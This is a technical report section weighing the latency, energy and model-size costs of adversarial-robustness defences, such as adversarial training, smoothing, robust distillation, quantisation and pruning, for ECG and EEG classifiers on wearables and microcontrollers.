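A classifier is too slow if its answers come too late to be useful or if signals arrive faster than it can process them. If each prediction takes 5 seconds and the patient's heartbeats are 0.8 seconds apart, the device classifies 12 of the 75 beats that arrive each minute, and the queue grows by 63 beats a minute.

No sourced response time was found for bedside arrhythmia alarms, implanted devices or seizure warnings. In studies of small devices, engineers base time limits on how often new data arrive. *Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers* (2026) uses a limit of 273 milliseconds, the time between heartbeats at a maximum heart rate of 220 beats a minute. *EEG-to-Gait Decoding via Phase-Aware Representation Learning* (2025) describes a brain-computer interface that decodes walking movements from the last two seconds of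 EEG and updates its output every 50 milliseconds.

The next table adds a resting heart rate, the four-second windows common in EEG studies and the 30-second recordings that Shao and colleagues used. It shows how many 5-millisecond passes the processor could run before the next input arrives, if it did nothing else.

| Task | Time between inputs | Passes that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding walking from EEG | 0.05 s | 10 |
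| Single heartbeats at 220 per minute | 0.27 s | 54 |
| Single heartbeats at 75 per minute | 0.8 s | 160 |
| Four-second EEG windows | 4 s | 800 |
| 30-second ECG recordings | 30 s | 6,000 |

Adversarial training and defensive distillation need only one pass through the network per prediction, as the undefended network does, so all three meet every time limit. Early exits and ensembles of three also meet every limit. Smoothing with 100 copies takes 0.5 seconds, which is fast enough to keep up with a resting heart but not a very fast one. Smoothing with 1,000 copies takes 5 seconds and can keep up only with the 30-second recordings, where it adds 5 seconds to the 30-second wait, compared with 0.5 seconds for 100 copies.

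Meeting these limits shows only that the processor keeps up. A clinical deadline could be looser, such as when an alarm sounds only after several abnormal beats in a row, or tighter, such as when an implanted device has to act within the current beat. A developer who calls a defence too slow should therefore state the task, the deadline, the processor and the measured time.

The times in the table are also for passes run one after another. A large graphics processor can process many noisy copies at once, which is why Cohen and colleagues needed only 1.5 milliseconds per copy for large photographs. The walking decoder's pass took under 5 milliseconds on an A100, a data-centre processor. Running 100 copies in sequence at that speed could take ten update intervals, but running them as one batch might take much less. A wearable has no such processor and must process the copies more or less one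 at a time.

### Measured times on small devices

Wearables usually run on a microcontroller, a cheap low-power chip with its own small memory. On such chips, some heartbeat classifiers can realistically complete a pass in about 5 milliseconds, but larger EEG networks can't.

Nagarajan and Polachan (2026), in *ArrythML*, timed two autoencoders on an ESP32-S3 microcontroller. Both train on normal heartbeats and flag a heartbeat as abnormal if they reconstruct it badly. *BioGAP-Ultra* (2025) gives an earlier measurement for a convolutional network with 21,100 weights on the GAP9, a microcontroller with a built-in accelerator for neural networks. *A Lightweight CNN-Attention-BiLSTM Architecture for Multi-Class Arrhythmia Classification* (2025) describes a test on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer with far more memory than a microcontroller.

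In *EEG2MCU*, Yukawa, Roychowdhury and colleagues (2026) ran an eight-layer network on an STM32H7 microcontroller with a Cortex-M7 processor. The network recognises emotions from four-second EEG windows. The table gives the measured time for one pass, three times that for three networks, and 100 times that for 100 noisy copies.

| Network | Device | One pass | Three passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
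| Heartbeats, fully connected | ESP32-S3 | 9 ms | 27 ms | 0.9 s |
| Heartbeats, convolutional | ESP32-S3 | 71 ms | 213 ms | 7.1 s |
| Convolutional, 21,100 weights | GAP9 | 10 ms | 31 ms | 1.0 s |
| ECG, several rhythms | Raspberry Pi 4 | 174 ms | 522 ms | 17 s |
| EEG, 19 electrodes | STM32H7 | 2.0 s | 5.9 s | 198 s |
| EEG, 62 electrodes | STM32H7 | 5.0 s | 15 s | 499 s |

On these devices, smoothing with 100 copies is too slow to classify every heartbeat, even at a resting heart rate. Ensembles of three would take 27 and 213 milliseconds per prediction on the two heartbeat networks, which is fast enough to keep up with a heart rate of 220 beats per minute.

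The EEG network leaves much less time for defences. With all 62 electrodes, an undefended pass takes 5.0 seconds, which is already longer than the four-second window. Yukawa and colleagues kept only the 19 most useful electrodes, which cut the time to 2.0 seconds but lowered accuracy from 78.1% to 73.4%. Two passes would then take almost the whole window, and three would overrun it. If early exits added 12% here as well, a pass would take about 2.2 seconds. Adversarial training would leave the time at 2.0 seconds but could lower accuracy further.

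Yukawa and colleagues cite another slow EEG network, which has 7.8 million weights and took 1.7 seconds on a GAP9, not counting signal preparation. In their own network, the first layer takes most of the time because it is the only one that reads every electrode. The number of electrodes can therefore affect latency more than the choice between these defences.

The fully connected heartbeat network is fast, but its accuracy on the ESP32-S3 was only 70%, rising to 82% when Nagarajan and Polachan left out records with noise, unusual waveforms or doubtful labels. A more accurate classifier may need more time to make each prediction.

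In some systems, preparing the signal takes longer than classifying it. *Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers* estimates 3.54 milliseconds for preparing a heartbeat and 0.005 milliseconds for classifying it, on a chip with configurable circuits running at 1 MHz. If a developer used randomised smoothing with 100 copies and added the noise to the raw ECG, each copy would have to be prepared separately. This would take about 355 milliseconds and miss the 273-millisecond limit. If the noise were added after preparation, processing all the copies would take about 4 milliseconds, including the preparation. But the guarantee would then cover changes to the prepared signal, and an attacker at the electrodes changes the raw one. This calculation is rough, because a classifier built from lookup tables may not suit Gaussian noise.

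Battery life can rule out a defence that meets the deadline. The GAP9 network uses 0.36 millijoules per pass, and the whole wearable, including recording and wireless transmission, draws 19.6 milliwatts. Classifying 100 noisy copies every four seconds would take only about one second of processing, but it would use 36 millijoules each time, or 9 milliwatts on average, raising the wearable's power draw by nearly half. An ensemble of three on the same schedule would use about 0.3 milliwatts, and an adversarially trained network would use 0.09 milliwatts, the same as an undefended one.

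## Making a robust classifier small enough for a wearable

Adversarial training leaves prediction time unchanged only if the developer keeps the same network. A network small enough for a watch may be too simple to label attacked signals correctly, in which case the developer has to choose between a larger, slower network and weaker protection. Developers can try to avoid this choice by training a small network to imitate a large one, or by rounding a trained network's weights or deleting some of them. These methods can reduce robustness without changing accuracy on unattacked signals.

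### Why a robust boundary can need a larger network

Suppose a classifier uses two measurements from each heartbeat, in arbitrary units. Two normal beats lie at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and an abnormal beat lies at (0, 1). A horizontal line at a height of 0.5 separates the normal beats from the abnormal one. An attacker who can change each measurement by up to 0.6 can move each beat anywhere within a square around it. The abnormal beat can then drop to 0.4 and the normal ones can rise to 0.6, so the line misclassifies them. No other straight line separates the abnormal beat's square from the two normal ones.

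A robust rule still exists, because the squares don't overlap. The classifier can label a beat abnormal when its first measurement is between −1 and 1. But this rule needs two boundaries instead of one, so the network needs extra units. At a budget of 0.4, the single line would still be enough.

Mądry and colleagues argued in 2017 that a classifier needs a larger network to resist attacks than to label unaltered inputs, and they tested this on images. They started with a digit network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, then kept doubling its size. Small networks trained on PGD-attacked digits gave every image the same label, although ordinary training could make them accurate. The loss on attacked images fell as the networks grew. For photographs, the team made most layers ten times wider.

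Doubling the width of every layer in a convolutional network roughly quadruples the multiplications, because each inner layer applies every filter to every channel it receives. A tenfold increase in width multiplies them by about a hundred. If an ECG network took 5 milliseconds per pass and needed twice the width to become robust, a pass could take up to 20 milliseconds.

*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) also gives a theoretical argument that robust networks need more capacity. It measures capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of signals that a network design can label in every possible way. To fit $n$ signals of $d$ samples each robustly, the capacity has to grow at least in proportion to $n \times d$, while about $n \log n$ is enough for an ordinary fit. That bound is high for ECGs with 9,000 samples, but it applies to designs that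 can fit arbitrary labels. Real heart rhythms are far more regular, so a developer can't use the theorem to work out how large an ECG network has to be.

Later image studies suggest a weaker link between size and robustness. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019), wider networks resisted gradient-based attacks better but were more vulnerable to Carlini and Wagner's attack, apparently because their gradients were smaller. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) found far fewer errors under PGD in larger networks, but cautions that the attack itself may have failed on them. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that larger networks tend to be more robust within a family of designs, though sometimes only slightly, and that size and robustness have little correlation across families.

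Unequal training time can also distort comparisons between networks of different widths. In one experiment in *The Price of Robustness* (2026), narrow digit classifiers trained for up to seven epochs and the widest for only two. The expected benefit of width appeared only once every network trained for seven epochs.

### Network size on ECG and EEG

No study turned up that measures how robust accuracy changes with the size of an ECG or EEG network. *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT)* comes closest, finding that larger EEG networks could be trained with a larger budget before clean accuracy suffered. This fits the heartbeat example, where the second boundary became necessary only at the larger budget, but it doesn't show how network size affects robust accuracy.

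Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, tested two undefended EEG networks that were both about 57% accurate on clean recordings of four imagined movements. Under a PGD attack, accuracy fell to 23% for EEGNet and 42% for ShallowConvNet. ShallowConvNet is the larger network, with 57,804 weights to EEGNet's 1,676 in the versions used for ABAT, but the two also differ in filter length, activation function and pooling, any of which could explain the gap.

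Chowdhury and Hossain report the opposite pattern. In their tests, a "lightweight" network kept 73% accuracy under FGSM, while three established EEG networks fell below 7%. But the established networks reached only 25% to 48% on clean signals, against 88% for the new one, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size. FGSM is also a one-step attack, which is too weak to establish how size affects robustness.

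Adversarial training has worked on EEGNet, one of the smallest networks in use, without making it give every signal the same label. I therefore see no evidence yet that body-signal classifiers need a larger network to resist perturbations of the usual small size. Tasks whose classes are closer together could need one. According to *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019), a network for such a task can have enough capacity for ordinary training but too little for adversarial training.

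### Three kinds of distillation

Three procedures with similar names train a second network on the outputs of a first, and only two of them make the network smaller.

| Procedure | Second network | Signals it trains on | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Same size | Clean | Resist attacks |
| Knowledge distillation | Smaller | Clean | Save computation |
| Robust distillation | Usually smaller | Attacked | Both |

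Knowledge distillation is already in use for wearable ECGs. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Edge–Cloud Collaborative ECG-Assisted Diagnostic System*, trained a student network with 6,417 weights to read one lead by imitating a teacher that reads twelve. A small student can be accurate but have no resistance to attacks. When Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, distilled an undefended photo classifier into a smaller one, the student's accuracy was 93.5% on clean images and 0% under PGD attack.

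Robust distillation is their remedy. It attacks the student during training and teaches it to answer as the teacher does on the clean original:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\alpha T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\left(S^T_\theta(x+\delta),\, G^T(x)\right) + (1-\alpha)\, L\left(S^T_\theta(x), y\right)\right].$$

- $G^T(x)$ is the teacher's list of class probabilities for the clean signal, at temperature $T$. The teacher's weights stay fixed.
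- $S^T_\theta(x+\delta)$ is the student's list for the attacked copy. PGD chooses $\delta$ within the budget to raise the student's own loss on the true label.
- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two lists match and grows as they move apart.
- $T^2$ makes up for the smaller gradients that come from dividing the logits by $T$. At the temperature of 30 used for CIFAR-10, it is 900.
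- The last term is the student's ordinary loss on the clean signal, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between it and the imitation term.

Lowering $\alpha$ raises the student's clean accuracy but makes it less robust. On photographs, changing $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.95 raised clean accuracy from 82.6% to 84.7% and lowered accuracy under PGD from 50.4% to 46.3%.

When $\alpha$ is 1, a temperature of 30 probably doesn't saturate the softmax as defensive distillation does. The teacher is trained at ordinary temperature, so its logits are of ordinary size, and so are those of a student that copies them.

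### What robust distillation gains on photographs

The next table gives Goldblum and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results as percentages. The teacher has 46.2 million weights and the student has 2.3 million. A pass through the student takes 1.4% as many multiplications and additions as a pass through the teacher. The teacher was trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images.

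| Network | Clean | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Large teacher | 84.9 | 56.6 |
| Student, knowledge distillation | 85.6 | 21.7 |
| Student, adversarial training without a teacher | 80.5 | 46.9 |
| Student, robust distillation | 82.6 | 50.4 |

A student can inherit some robustness from a robust teacher even when it trains only on clean images, but not reliably. With a different large teacher, ordinary knowledge distillation produced a student with 5% accuracy under PGD. Most of the student's robustness comes from training on attacked images, and the teacher adds about 3.5 points. This gain was the same size when Goldblum and colleagues ran PGD for 1,000 steps.

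Distilling a medium-sized network into a copy of its own design raised accuracy under PGD from 44.5% to 51.2%, so the teacher doesn't need to be larger than the student. With plain adversarial training, the small network was about as accurate under PGD as the large one (46.9% and 45.8%), but the large one was 4 points more accurate on clean images.

Robust distillation took 41 hours on one GPU, excluding the time to train the teacher. Adversarial training of the same small network took just as long. A version of robust distillation that reuses gradients took 5 hours, and the resulting network had about 37% accuracy under PGD attack. *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023) reviews later variants, which use the teacher to compute the attack, give less weight to the teacher's unreliable outputs, or also train the student to match the teacher's gradients.

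### Robust distillation on heartbeats

In *Ultra-Efficient Edge Cardiac Disease Detection Towards Real-Time Precision Health*, Wong, Nerbonne and Zhang (2023) applied this loss to ECGs. (This is a different Wong from the one who revived single-step training.) They cut recordings from the MIT-BIH database into windows of about 0.9 seconds, one per heartbeat, and sorted the beats into five classes: normal, supraventricular ectopic, ventricular ectopic, fusion and unknown. The teacher has 214,277 weights and the student has 4,756, about 45 times fewer.

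A student trained by ordinary knowledge distillation was about as accurate as the teacher on clean beats but mislabelled a large share of attacked ones. The robustly distilled student was 96.0% accurate under attacks with a budget of 0.03, but its average F1 score was only 0.734.

Rare classes explain the gap between accuracy and the study's averages, because they hardly affect accuracy but count as much as common classes in the averages. The study can't have weighted its averages by the number of beats in each class, because average recall (the share of a class's beats that the network finds) would then have equalled accuracy instead of being 0.716.

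The unknown class has the fewest beats, and it was the only one that robust training did not improve. If its F1 score were zero, an average of 0.92 across the other four classes would give an overall average of 0.734. If that class also made up 10 of every 10,000 beats, missing all of them would lower accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. The student may therefore be good at the other four classes, but the 96% is not enough to establish this.

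It is also unclear how much the teacher helped, because Wong and colleagues did not compare their student with an equally small network that had adversarial training but no teacher. On photographs, the benefit of distillation shrank to a few points when measured against such a network. The teacher trained only on clean signals, so the student's resistance must come mainly from the attacks in its own training. Using an undefended teacher may not matter much, though, since Shao and colleagues lost only about one point that way with two ECG networks of equal size.

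The choice of data probably makes the results look better than they would be on a watch. The team kept 23 of the database's 48 recordings after checking signal quality, and describes those 23 as relatively clean. It then split the data into training (80%), validation (10%) and test (10%) sets, and doesn't mention separating them by patient. If the split was by heartbeat, nearly every patient in the test set was also in the training set.

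The strength of the attack is even harder to judge, because the paper does not name the attack, give its number of steps, or state a unit for its budget of 0.03. If the budget is in millivolts per sample, it is 30 microvolts, three times the usual ECG budget. If it limits the overall size of the perturbation, the average change per sample is about 18 times smaller. The attack did fool the undefended student, so it was not trivial, but the 96% is provisional until someone repeats the test with a stronger, fully described attack.

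### Fewer weights and faster predictions

Wong and colleagues expect the student to fit on an Arm Cortex-M4, a common microcontroller design, but they did not measure its running time or energy use on any chip. It could plausibly fit in memory, since its weights take 19 kilobytes at four bytes each, compared with 857 kilobytes for the teacher's.

Speed is less certain because part of the paper's description of the student is wrong or incomplete. According to the paper, the student has the same depth as the teacher, half as many feature maps in the convolutional layers and a quarter as many neurons in the fully connected ones. These changes would shrink each layer by at most a factor of 16, so they can't explain a 45-fold reduction.

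If the number of feature maps really were only halved, most convolutional layers would need a quarter as many multiplications. Those layers reuse each weight at many positions along the signal and usually account for most of the computing time, while fully connected layers use each weight once. The student could therefore have 45 times fewer weights than the teacher but run only about four times faster.

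### Rounding and deleting weights

Quantisation stores a network's values with fewer bits, usually 8 instead of 32, which cuts the memory for weights to a quarter. Pruning sets some weights to zero, and the simplest method chooses those already closest to zero. Either can follow any kind of training.

Rounding can cause gradient masking because a rounded value changes in jumps. If a network rounds to the nearest tenth, 0.52 and 0.54 both become 0.5, so a small change has no effect and the calculated gradient is zero. PGD has no direction to follow, even though a slightly larger change might alter the label. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, found severe masking in image networks and no real protection. An attacker can get around the masking by computing gradients as if the rounding step's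 output rose in a straight line with its input, or by creating adversarial examples on the unrounded network and using them against the rounded one.

Rounding can also make a network easier to fool. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) reports that 5-bit rounding hardly changed clean accuracy on photographs but lowered accuracy under FGSM by 25.3% in one test and 9.2% in another. A perturbation grows as it passes through the layers, and coarser rounding increased this growth.

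Rounding the weights of an adversarially trained network can reduce its robustness as well as its accuracy. In the linear example from the earlier sections, robust training left a total of 0.25 on the clean recording and 0.15 under the worst attack. If rounding lowered both by 0.2, the clean recording would keep its label but the attacked one would not. A developer who checked only clean accuracy would miss the damage. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020) found that adversarially trained image networks are vulnerable to rounding errors, and concluded that adversarial training can't be applied directly to quantised networks.

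The same caution applies to pruning. In the linear example, adversarial training shrinks 200 of the 300 weights to zero, and deleting those doesn't change the output, but the useful and useless weights in a deep network are rarely so easy to tell apart. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) reviews 26 pruning methods that try to keep image networks robust. In the largest group, the developer typically trains the full network on attacked images, prunes it, and then trains it on attacked images again to repair the damage. Piras and colleagues retested existing methods under the same conditions because their inventors had tested them with different attacks.

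### Compressed EEG networks

Recent evidence on EEGs comes only from networks without adversarial training. Rehman and Shafique trained networks on one session from each of nine people and tested them on another. Their PGD attack used 20 steps, five restarts and a budget of about 0.5% of the signal's standard deviation. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Network | Version | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
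| EEGNet | Full | 57.4 | 22.8 |
| | 8-bit | 57.4 | 22.6 |
| | 50% of weights deleted | 58.4 | 23.6 |
| | 70% of weights deleted | 26.0 | 24.0 |
| ShallowConvNet | Full | 57.7 | 42.4 |
| | 8-bit | 57.6 | 42.1 |
| | 50% of weights deleted | 57.5 | 42.1 |

Compression that preserved clean accuracy neither improved nor reduced accuracy under attack. Deleting 70% of EEGNet's weights left its clean accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the attack lowered it by only 2 points. A study that reported only this drop could make the network look robust.

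Rehman and Shafique also checked for gradient masking. Attacks computed on the full EEGNet left the 8-bit version with 22.8% accuracy, almost the same as the 22.6% under direct attack, so rounding had not hidden the gradients. Against the half-pruned network, transferred attacks were about one percentage point less effective than direct ones. An attacker who has the full network therefore hardly needs the compressed copy on the device.

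These results can't show whether compression removes robustness gained from adversarial training, because the networks had none to begin with. No test of this on ECGs or EEGs turned up, so the evidence for the warning still comes from images. A developer who compresses a robust classifier should repeat the attacks on the final version.

Compression doesn't always save time either. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer much more powerful than a wearable's microcontroller, 8-bit arithmetic cut ShallowConvNet's latency by 26% but made EEGNet take 2.09 times as long. One of EEGNet's layers still ran at 32 bits, and converting values between the two formats probably took more time than the 8-bit arithmetic saved. Pruning sets some weights to zero, which saves no time if the chip still multiplies by them.
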